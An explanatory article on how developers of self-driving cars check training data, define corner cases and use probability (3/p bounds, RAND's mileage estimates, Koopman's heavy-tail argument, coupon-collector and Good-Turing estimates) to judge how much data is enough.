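# Checking training data and finding corner cases before self-driving vehicles are deployed

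## Training data, operating conditions and corner cases in self-driving cars

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. Cameras and other sensors record the surroundings, and the software uses the recordings to steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers write some of that software by hand, but much of the rest consists of machine-learning models, which learn from examples. To train a model, developers record a lot of driving, label the recordings with the right answers and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The American robotaxi company Waymo reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

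A model trained on examples tends to do well in situations like those in its training data and can fail in others. Before a release, the developer therefore has to judge whether the data is labeled correctly, whether it covers the conditions the car will drive in, and which rare situations are missing. A corner case, which many engineers call an "edge case", is a situation that the system may handle badly because it is rare in the training data or missing from it. Several other definitions are in use, and the choice of definition affects what a check of the data can find.

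### What the models learn

Traditional self-driving software is a chain of modules. Perception detects objects, lanes and traffic signals using data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering and braking. The first three modules can each be a learned model, with perception trained on labelled objects, prediction on recorded movements of other road users, and planning on recorded driving.

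In a driving system built from separate modules, the weak points are the connections between them. A perception model can score well on detection but make errors where the planner needs accuracy, and a prediction model can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the rise of end-to-end models to this problem. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines an end-to-end model strictly, as a single network that takes in sensor data and puts out a planned path or driving commands. Developers often train such a network by imitation learning, adjusting it until it does what an expert driver did in the same situation. The 2026 survey uses the term more loosely, for any system whose learned parts and training objectives centre on the final driving behaviour.

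Waymo's system lies somewhere between the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned component combines camera, lidar and radar signals into objects and other features. A second, a model trained on both images and text, interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle on a road that is otherwise clear to drive. A third takes in the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Training adjusts the components together, but the system still produces explicit objects and a road layout along the way, and a separate layer on board tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. (This is a company describing its own product. It explains the design and is no evidence of how well the design works.)

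What a developer can check depends on the software's design. If the software produces a list of objects, someone can compare the list with the labels and see that it missed a cyclist. A pure end-to-end model produces only a path. In *WOD-E2E*, which presents a Waymo dataset for training and testing such models, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) count it as an advantage that end-to-end systems need fewer human labels for intermediate concepts. Using fewer labels saves money, but it also removes one way to find mistakes.

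### A labelled frame, and how developers divide the data

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset that shows what labelling involves. Two cars, each with six cameras, one lidar and five radars, drove in Boston and Singapore. The team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving. Annotators labelled two frames per second, about 40,000 in all, where a frame is the sensors' record of one instant. They gave each object from 23 classes a class name, a three-dimensional box (position, width, length, height and the direction it faces) and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. The average frame holds seven pedestrians and twenty vehicles. Annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a child entirely hidden behind a van has no label.

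The nuScenes team chose the scenes by hand, looking for dense traffic, rare classes such as ambulances and animals, and risky events such as jaywalking. How often something appears in the dataset is therefore a poor guide to how often it happens on the road. Even with this selection, the most common class has about 10,000 labels for every label of the least common one. Rain accounts for 19.4% of the labelled frames and night for 11.6%.

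In Xu and colleagues' dataset for end-to-end models, each 20-second segment contains video from eight cameras, a simple routing command (straight, left or right) and the car's recent movement. The label is the path the car took over the next five seconds. But several paths may be acceptable, for example when a flock of birds lands on the road, and a model that chose a different good path would count as wrong if this were the only label. So expert raters also scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 for part of the data.

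Developers divide a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the training set, then tune it on the validation set by comparing versions and keeping the best. They hold back the test set until the end, so that the final score comes from data that influenced neither training nor tuning. ("Validation" can also mean, more broadly, checking that data or a system is fit for its purpose.) *CrossRay3D* (2025) gives the usual split of nuScenes as 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The split keeps scenes whole because two frames half a second apart are nearly identical, and splitting by single frames would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

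A test set of this kind measures how well the model does on data similar to its training data. If the cars never drove in snow, the training, validation and test sets all lack snow, so the test cannot measure how the model performs in it. Xu and colleagues use a somewhat harder test. They use 2,037 of their 4,021 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, and some cities appear only in the test set. A model's score therefore partly reflects how well it handles streets absent from its training data. The test still covers only places that Waymo's cars had visited.

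### Data in place of a specification

In ordinary safety engineering, somebody first writes down what the software must do, and others then check the software against that specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined how learned models fit ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. The standard assumes a complete specification, but perception tasks such as recognising a pedestrian have none, because people grasp such categories partly through examples and rules capture them only in part. By Salay and Czarnecki's weighted count, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods become unusable without a specification, even when engineers can read the inner workings of the software.

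Written definitions of "pedestrian" quickly fail. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot". That leaves out someone in a wheelchair, whom the car must also avoid. "Person" is closer to the intent, but it also includes bus passengers. The instructions that developers give their annotators are the closest thing to a written definition, and they work because the annotators already know what a pedestrian is, while the model has only the finished labels.

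The training examples therefore serve as an incomplete specification. A written rule such as "stop for any person in the lane" applies to countless cases that nobody has listed, whereas a training set covers only its own examples and any similar cases to which the model generalises. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a written specification. They add that even a representative set may contain too few dangerous cases, because these are often rarer. The white paper is slightly more favourable and treats the data as a complement to explicit requirements, provided the data is representative. On either view, someone has to find out what the data leaves undefined.

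A model still produces an output when its behavior is undefined. Koopman, drawing on about 30 years of work on self-driving safety, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If the training data contains dry roads and wet roads, a road that is still damp after rain lies between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both groups, so the data gives no basis for any response.

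### The operational design domain

A driving system is meant to work only in a set of conditions called its operational design domain (ODD), so its developer does not need data on every road in the world. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the engineering association SAE and lists limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

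The description of an actual operational design domain (ODD) can be short. In a statement dated 14 August 2026 for California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its ODD covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and in all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread buildup of snow or ice, when the cars do not drive without a human.

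The ODD tells a developer which gaps in the data matter. Missing snow is acceptable for a car that stays parked when it snows, but missing fog is a defect in Waymo's case. The ODD is less help with corner cases, because a condition such as "all rain" covers a great many things that can happen in the rain. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* that an ODD description would leave out many corner cases by definition, since its writers list the conditions they have thought of. A grid of conditions and values can generate odd combinations, such as fog at noon in a tunnel, but it cannot express a corner case that lies in the order of events. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) note in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that novel situations can arise even within a well-specified ODD. Finding them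 becomes most pressing when a developer wants to widen the ODD.

### Five levels of corner case

The most widely used classification comes from a group at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases in camera data into five levels, by how hard they are to detect in theory. Heidecker and colleagues then extended the scheme to lidar and radar, splitting the lowest level into hardware faults (a dead pixel, a broken lidar mirror) and physical effects (glare, interference between radars). The lidar and radar examples below are from Heidecker and colleagues' table, which *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces.

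| Level | What is unusual | Camera example | Lidar or radar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The raw signal | Sunlight at a tunnel exit overexposes the image | Black cars disappear from the lidar data |
| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Piles of snow line the streets | Snow or rain affects the radar signal |
| Object | A single unfamiliar thing | A bear stands in a residential street | A dust cloud appears in the lidar data |
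| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A storm has blown a tree onto the street | A sweeper is cleaning the sidewalk |
| Scenario | A course of events over time | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | The same kind of event, across several scans |

Corner cases at the lower four levels can appear in a single frame, but those at the scenario level need a sequence of frames. Breitenstein and colleagues divide scenario-level cases into three types. An anomalous scenario is new and dangerous, like the person behind the trailer. A novel scenario is new but harmless, such as joining a freeway for the first time after training that included lane changes and turns but no freeway entrance. A risky scenario is familiar but dangerous, such as overtaking a cyclist.

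The scheme was partly meant as a checklist for planning recordings, with its examples compared to stage directions, and it is useful for that. It is less consistent as a definition. The freeway entrance is a corner case only because a particular training set lacked it, the cyclist is one even though the training set contains cyclists, and the bear would be strange to anyone. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such examples reflect what people find difficult and ignore what a given dataset covers. Their strongest example is the traffic jam, which the scheme lists as a scene-level anomaly. BMW and Daimler sell systems that drive the car only in traffic jams, with a human ready to take over, so a jam is the normal case for those systems.

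Heidecker and colleagues made another addition that matters more for checks before release. Alongside the sensor, the content of the scene and the course of events, they name a "method layer" for corner cases that arise because the model itself reaches its limits. The causes include incomplete training data, the model's architecture, since each design favours some errors over others, and sensitivity to image changes too small for a person to notice. Even in an ordinary scene, such as a pedestrian in a green shirt in front of a green hedge, one model may separate the two while another trained on the same recordings does not. Zhou and Beyerer (2023), in *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving*, also look for causes in both the network and the data points available for development. If this is right, finding every corner case requires running the model as well as inspecting the dataset.

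### Rare compared with what?

Most definitions contain the word "rare" or something close to it, and they disagree about the thing being counted.

Some researchers use "corner case" to mean an unusual event on the road. Xu and colleagues ran automatic search rules over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded roughly 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. That figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on the search rules (for construction zones, debris, cars cutting in and so on) and on what the reviewers considered unusual. It also is not measured against any model's training data. People in the industry often use the term the same way. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. The same article says that many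 robotaxi mishaps do not count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses.

Koopman rejects that reasoning and treats a situation as a corner case when the training data has too little of it, however common it may be outside the data. Winter parkas are a corner case for a system trained in summer. New combinations of ordinary things are also corner cases. A vehicle should respond differently to a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign than to a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, although people, poles and stop signs are in every dataset. Schmidt and colleagues similarly define a corner case mathematically, as an input of near-zero probability under the training data. Under their definition, adding the missing examples removes the corner case, and a risky but well-recorded manoeuvre, such as passing parked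 cars from behind which a child might run, is more a problem of driving behaviour than a gap in perception data.

Others define corner cases by the model's errors. This view also has a mathematical form, in which an input is a corner case if its expected loss (a number for how wrong the output is likely to be), multiplied by a weight for how much the input matters to the driving task, exceeds a chosen threshold. A missed pedestrian three metres ahead therefore counts more than one at the far end of the street. Schmidt and colleagues object that the weights are ambiguous and that which inputs qualify depends on the model. The second objection is fair if the aim is to describe a dataset, but dependence on the model is desirable when deciding whether a particular car is ready.

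An older definition by Koopman and colleagues, which Rahmani and colleagues quote, combines the first two views. It covers rare situations that the design did not capture but that will occur often enough in a full-sized fleet to be a problem. Later writers added "novel" to "rare" to include things like e-scooters, which were new to traffic at first but then became common. They also wanted to reserve "edge case" for an extreme value of one parameter and "corner case" for an unusual combination of normal values, but Rahmani and colleagues found that the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

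Koopman's current definition is also weak because it makes any mistake by the car, equipment defects aside, a case of too little training by definition. "Too little training" then becomes a label for every such failure instead of a claim about the data, and the definition rules out Heidecker and colleagues' point that a model can fail on data that was plentiful in its training. Koopman does accept that retraining sometimes fails to fix a problem, as one would expect if the data were only part of the cause.

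### A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat

An example from Koopman shows clearly how the definitions differ. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, so the system associated yellow with road signs rather than people.

People in yellow coats are common on the road in a rainy city, so they are not a corner case there, and a search for events that make up 0.03% of driving could easily miss them. They are clearly a corner case in the training data until someone adds rainy days or road workers in yellow vests. Whether they are a corner case in terms of errors depends on the model. A network that relies on colour fails, while another that has learned the shape of a walking person from the same sunny recordings may do fine. Telling the two apart requires a labelled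 picture of a person in yellow to test them on.

The five levels don't settle whether this is a corner case either. Rain is a change of domain and the coat could count as an unfamiliar object, but a person on a sidewalk is neither in an unusual place nor in an unusual number. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that the system cannot predict. Breitenstein and colleagues adopted this definition. It sensibly excludes an aircraft high in the picture, but it also excludes someone in a yellow coat who crosses at a steady pace, because that person is easy to predict. Worse, the detector that Bolte, Bär and colleagues built on this definition takes the class of each object from a perception network and treats only movable things as relevant, so it would exclude a person whom the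 network had mistaken for a traffic sign.

Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) includes all rain, so a car like Waymo's has to handle the coat regardless of what it is called. For checking data before release, the most useful count is how often a situation appears in the training data, because developers can make this count early and use it to decide what to collect. It misses failures that come from the model, which only tests on labelled examples can find. How often a situation occurs on the road and how bad the outcome would be still matter for deciding which gap to close first. Using road frequency alone can lead developers to assume that a common situation is already covered or that an uncommon one is unimportant. Uncommon situations form a heavy tail, which means that there are very many kinds, each of them rare, and together they happen often.

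### Detection before release and detection on the road

A corner-case detector can be used offline or online. Offline, a developer runs it over recorded driving and keeps the unusual parts for testing, or for labelling and retraining (a loop that engineers call the data engine). Online, it runs in the car and warns the driving system when the situation is unfamiliar. Bolte and colleagues proposed a single framework for both uses. The two can share the same underlying score, but they place different demands on it.

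Developers search recorded driving offline for corner cases because most of it is repetitive. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said less than 1% of its fleet's data is helpful, Tech Brew reported. An offline detector can run for hours and can use what happened both before and after a given frame. The developer sets how many cases it should return. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed case leaves a gap in the training set, though another search may still find the case.

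Online, the detector has a fraction of a second to decide, using only the data recorded so far. A false alarm may cause needless braking or an unnecessary call to a remote assistant. If the detector misses a corner case, the car drives on as normal. Koopman considers this an unsolved problem, since learned models tend to be overconfident on the inputs they were least prepared for. A warning also has to lead to some action. Bogdoll and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, suggest that a car blinded by low sun could rely more on lidar and radar, and they note that companies often bring in remote assistance when the car detects a corner case or leaves its ODD.

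Waymo's "Critic" model reviews driving logs offline for poor behaviour. Its on-board layer works online, checking whether proposed paths are safe and legal, but not whether the scene is familiar. If such a layer relied on the same list of objects as the planner, it would also fail to account for a person missing from that list.

The training data limits how useful a detector is both offline and on board. Bolte and colleagues distinguish a novelty, which is anything the detector's training data lacked, from an anomaly, which departs from normal traffic. The two coincide only when the training data is diverse enough. A detector trained only on sunny recordings will flag every rainy street, even though rain is normal. Offline, this is useful because it shows the developer that the training data lacks rain, and the developer can then record some. On board, the same detector would warn for as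 long as the rain lasted, and the warning would not change if a person in a yellow coat appeared.

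## What statistics says about events too rare to appear in the data

A developer who searches a dataset for people in yellow raincoats may find none. Such people may be extremely rare where the car will drive, or the dataset may be too small. Elementary probability shows how common they could plausibly be even though the dataset contains none. The same calculation in reverse gives the amount of data needed to be fairly sure of seeing something of a given frequency at least once.

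### Seeing an event once

Suppose an event has probability p of appearing in any one sample, where a sample could be a mile of driving, a recorded scene or a whole trip. The chance that one sample lacks the event is 1 − p. If the samples are independent, so that the content of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that n samples all lack it is (1 − p)^n. To see the event at least once with confidence c, the developer needs enough samples to bring that chance down to 1 − c. Solving for n gives

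n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the formula at 95% confidence becomes n ≈ 3/p. An event that occurs in one sample out of 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With only 10,000 samples, it would appear once on average, but there would be a 37% chance of missing it altogether. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 50% more samples (4.6/p instead of 3/p), whereas an event ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

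A single example is also of little use for training or testing. To collect at least ten with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 15.7/p samples, or 157,000 for the event above.

The formula also implies that if an event never appears in n independent samples, its probability is below about 3/n, again at 95% confidence. So even if a sample of a thousand scenes contains no yellow raincoats, they could still appear in about one scene in 333.

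Common behavior needs far less data. Wang, Liu and Zhao (2017), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, surveyed 26 papers and found that studies modelling ordinary driving behavior used about 288 minutes of data on average, while studies of accidents used about three years of records. In their own method, they estimate the distribution of car-following behavior (speeds, gaps and so on) and add data until the estimate hardly changes. This stopping rule is sensible for ordinary car-following but would be bad for corner cases, because including or omitting an event with a probability of one in a million barely changes the estimated distribution.

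### Miles without a death

The best-known use of the formula concerns the safety of the whole car. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a failure to show that they fail no more often than people do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting p = 0.0000000109 into the formula gives 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

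The number of miles required depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Reported injuries happen 77 times per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a vehicle's injury rate is no higher than that. The level of confidence matters less. At 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, the requirement for deaths falls to about 64 million miles.

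The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Their test for whether the cars are safer than human drivers needs roughly 5 billion miles if the cars' true death rate is 20% lower. Estimating a safer car's death rate with the same precision takes more miles, because the car causes fewer deaths per mile.

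Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven that far. It counts more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news report. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet adds about 50 million miles every quarter. Other companies are far behind. Tesla announced in September that it had driven its first million miles without a safety monitor in the car, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

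RAND's test requires 275 million miles without the failure in question, so driving that distance is not enough by itself. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies that its cars were involved in about three. That count includes crashes regardless of fault, and serious injury is a broader category than death. The comparison also needs a benchmark that covers similar driving. The figure of 1.09 covers every kind of American road and every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the average. Waymo's miles come from roads that the company mapped in advance, a limit that Quartz (2026) also reported. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns against comparing driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

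Those miles were driven after release and by many versions of the software, which makes them harder to use as evidence before a new release. At the current pace, a version that is replaced after three months collects about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, that many miles would only show that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. To count the old version's miles toward the new one, a developer has to argue that the update made nothing worse, and the formula doesn't help with that argument.

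### Many kinds of surprise

Counting miles treats all failures alike, but a developer who wants to fix them also needs to know how many different kinds there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows how much this matters, starting from a rule of thumb that testing should cover three to ten times the average distance between critical mishaps. The lower end is the same 3/p bound. If a critical mishap happens every 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

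Now suppose the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In Koopman's first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion test miles reveal each kind about ten times, and the engineers can fix them all. In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same test still produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every one is a different kind, so the engineers see about 1% of the kinds. If they fix all of those perfectly, 99% of the original rate remains, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

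The same arithmetic applies to the cases in between. If K kinds are equally common and the overall rate is one surprise per million miles, the chance that a particular kind never appears in a billion miles is e^(−1000/K). This is also the share of the original rate that remains after the fixes.

| Kinds of surprise | Miles per surprise of one kind | Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | Average miles between surprises after the fixes |
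|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 99.995% | 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, just halving the overall rate of surprises would take 69 billion miles of testing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a short post on the same argument, concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them, and that cars will also need a way to notice when they face a surprise.

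The word "could" is appropriate because Koopman's slide on the real world puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the two cases are illustrations with invented numbers. They also leave out generalization by assuming that each fix cures only one kind of surprise. If adding pictures of people in yellow raincoats also teaches a model to recognize road workers in yellow vests, one fix covers two kinds, and the effective number of kinds is smaller than a list of situations would suggest. But the example also assumes that every fix works and breaks nothing else, which isn't true of real retraining, so the table could be wrong in either direction.

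### Rarity in a space of many variables

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024), engineers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University, argue that the main difficulty is that dangerous events are rare and lie in a space with a great many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and the behavior of everyone nearby. They don't consider it essential whether the distribution of these events has a long tail.

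Liu and Feng's earlier, longer version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), separates two problems. The older one, the "curse of dimensionality", is that combinations multiply so fast as the number of variables grows that any dataset becomes sparse. Twelve conditions with five possible values each make 244 million combinations. If all were equally likely, seeing one particular combination would take about 730 million samples by the 3/p bound. The second, the "curse of rarity", is that nearly all the data contain almost no information about the events of interest. Each problem makes the usual remedy for the other less effective. Deep learning copes well with many variables but needs plenty of informative examples. Statisticians have good methods for estimating rare events, but some of these become unreliable when there are many variables.

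Liu and Feng support this with a theorem about training. At each training step, the software takes a batch of samples, computes for each one the change in the model's parameters that would improve the result, and averages these changes into a "gradient". Suppose that only critical samples carry useful information, and that the changes from ordinary samples cancel out on average. In any single batch, the changes from ordinary samples cancel only roughly, which leaves noise in the gradient.

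The theorem compares the normal gradient with one computed from the same batch after setting the ordinary samples' contributions to zero. Both are correct on average. But if a fraction p of all samples is critical, the variance of the normal gradient (the usual measure of its noise) is at least 1/p times as large, which is a million times for one critical sample in a million. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity as the number of zeros in the probability, so a rarity of 6 means one in a million. In terms of the probability itself, the growth is only 1/p, the same as in the bound on seeing an event once.

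How far the theorem applies depends on two assumptions. The first is that ordinary data contribute nothing on average. This is plausible in Liu and Feng's main example, where a model learns to steer simulated background traffic into dangerous manoeuvres and learns nothing from a quiet stretch of road. It is less plausible for perception, where a model can learn something about an unusual pedestrian from thousands of ordinary ones. The second assumption is that the size of a sample's push on the model's parameters does not depend on whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng expect this to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. They add that neither assumption has to hold strictly for the noise to be a problem.

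They also write that techniques for rebalancing rare and common classes usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. Dangerous events also get rarer as the car improves, which leaves less data for improving it further. They propose collecting or generating more rare events, building models that generalize better from little data (people learn to drive in under a hundred hours), and making dangerous situations less frequent, for instance by driving more defensively or using roadside sensors. The collected or generated data must include both crashes and near misses that the car handled well, or the model cannot learn what separates the two.

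This argument answers Koopman on estimating a single overall rate, such as deaths per mile, because the number of miles needed depends on how rare deaths are, not on how many kinds of accident cause them. It does not answer Koopman on finding and fixing failures. Koopman's two cases have the same overall rate of surprises, but a billion miles of testing removes almost all the surprises from one car and leaves the other unchanged. High dimensionality explains why the second case might be the realistic one, since a space with hundreds of millions of combinations has room for 100,000 kinds of surprise.

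### Collecting every category

If driving can be sorted into a manageable list of scenario categories, a developer can ask how much data is needed to see all of them. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have every type. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer and colleagues treated each recorded scenario as a draw and each category as a type of coupon.

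A test that covers only known categories cannot show what is missing, so the method adds one imaginary category with a chosen small probability and scales down the other probabilities to keep the total at 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every category, including the imaginary one, has come up, and repeats this many times. The required dataset size is the number of draws that suffices in 95% of the runs. A dataset of that size should contain, with 95% confidence, every category more common than the imaginary one.

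Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) reran the test on real traffic in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They used highD, a public set of drone recordings of German highways, and cut it into three-second scenarios containing the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. A neural network sorted these into categories. It compresses each scenario into a short list of numbers, replaces the list with the nearest entry in a catalogue of typical scenarios, and tries to reconstruct the original from that entry. Training adjusts both the network and the catalogue. The team built catalogues with room for 64, 128 and 256 entries. The network used every entry in the two smaller catalogues and 253 in the largest.

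The table gives the number of scenarios they calculated for each catalogue, with the simple bound for a single event added for comparison.

| Probability of the imaginary category | Bound for that category alone | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

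Most of the numbers are close to what the rarest category would require on its own. After 3/p draws, the rarest category still has a 5% chance of being absent, while one four times as common has a chance of about 6 in a million and adds practically nothing to the total. The number of categories matters little by comparison: 64 equally common ones would take only about 460 draws. In the bottom row the imaginary category is by far the rarest, so all three catalogues need about 300,000 scenarios. (Three of the results lie slightly below the bound, which an exact calculation would not allow. Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations where their formula called for trillions, and an error of one or two percent is normal at that size.)

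The jump in the top row, from 3,853 to 29,986, has the same cause. The training data held 9,841 scenarios, so a category with a single member has an estimated probability of about 0.0001 and alone requires about 29,500 draws. The results suggest that the 128-category catalogue contained one such category and the 253-category catalogue contained two. These results can be reconciled with the earlier finding by Hauer and colleagues that the number of categories hardly affected the result, although Roßberg and colleagues present the two as contradictory. In the artificial datasets of the 2019 study, the imaginary category was the rarest, whereas dividing real traffic more finely creates known categories that are even rarer.

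By this test, highD is incomplete for categories with a probability of 0.0001, because its 9,841 training scenarios have only a 63% chance of including a given category that rare.

A developer can also make a dataset "complete" by choosing coarse categories. If the only category were "traffic", a single recording would complete the dataset. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories. With more categories, the scenarios in each were more alike, but predictions of whether a car would change lanes did not improve. Such an improvement might have served as a criterion for choosing the number.

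The frequencies also differ from those of real driving, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right each made up about a third. That helps a network learn all three, but on a real highway cars mostly stay in their lane. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of three-second stretches precede a change to the left. A category of left changes that makes up 0.001 of the balanced data would then make up only 0.001 × 0.02 / 0.333 = 0.00006 of real driving, and seeing it once in ordinary recordings would take 50,000 scenarios instead of 3,000. Categories of staying in lane would be more common in real driving than in the balanced data. The calculated sample sizes therefore apply to sampling from the balanced dataset, and a developer planning a recording campaign would first have to convert the frequencies to those of real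 driving.

Even the strictest setting in the table is lenient by road-safety standards. If the probabilities described ordinary driving at 60 miles per hour, a category with a probability of 0.00001 per three seconds would occur about once every 5,000 miles. In Koopman's easier case, each kind of surprise occurred once every 100 million miles.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The coupon-collector test requires the developer to pick a probability for the missing category. The Good-Turing estimate gets one from the data instead. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the total probability of all categories not yet seen as

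(number of categories seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

Suppose a developer has sorted 20 recorded scenarios: nine of a car following another, five lane changes, three cars cutting in, one deer, one wrong-way driver and one sofa on the road. Three categories have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next scenario belongs to a new category is 3/20, or 15%.

Removing one scenario at a time shows why. The deer appears in only one of the 20 scenarios, so it would have been new given the other 19. A lane change would not have been new, because removing one leaves four others. Only three of the 20 scenarios belong to categories seen once, so it is reasonable to expect about a 3 in 20 chance that the next scenario drawn will belong to a new category.

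This estimate can distinguish Koopman's two cases long before the billion miles are driven. After 100 million miles, the cars have met about 100 surprises in either case. If there are 100 possible kinds, about 37 of them will have appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next surprise is new is about 37%. If there are 100,000 kinds, practically all 100 surprises will be of kinds seen only once, and the estimate is close to 100%. After the full billion miles, the estimates are almost zero and 99%. The 99% matches Koopman's example, where surprises still occur at 99% of the original rate after the fixes, but the developer can estimate it without knowing how many kinds exist.

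The estimate is only a total, so it can't be used to tell whether the unseen 15% consists of five categories or five thousand, or whether any of them is dangerous. When no category appears exactly once, the estimate is zero. This is too optimistic, because a category with a probability of up to about 3/n could still be missing from n samples.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on recognizing that a scenario is new. A person would give the sofa its own category, but the network of Roßberg and colleagues, once trained, would put it in an existing one, because it assigns every scenario to the nearest entry in a catalogue of preset size. The training method also pulls rarely used entries toward the data so that they get used more, which tends to reduce the number of categories with a single member. A low Good-Turing estimate from such a catalogue could therefore result from the sorting method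 as much as from the traffic. Scores for how well actual datasets cover their operating conditions also depend on the chosen categories.

### What the formulas take for granted

All of these calculations need a probability or samples that represent future driving. For an event nobody has recorded, the probability is unknown, and the data give only an upper bound of 3/n. A developer can plan for an event with a probability of one in a million, but choosing that figure over one in a billion is a judgement about how much risk to accept. Developers can estimate road frequencies from hand-picked recordings only if they kept track of how they picked them. Accelerated testing in simulation deliberately makes dangerous events more frequent, so developers also need the true frequencies to convert its results back to rates on the road.

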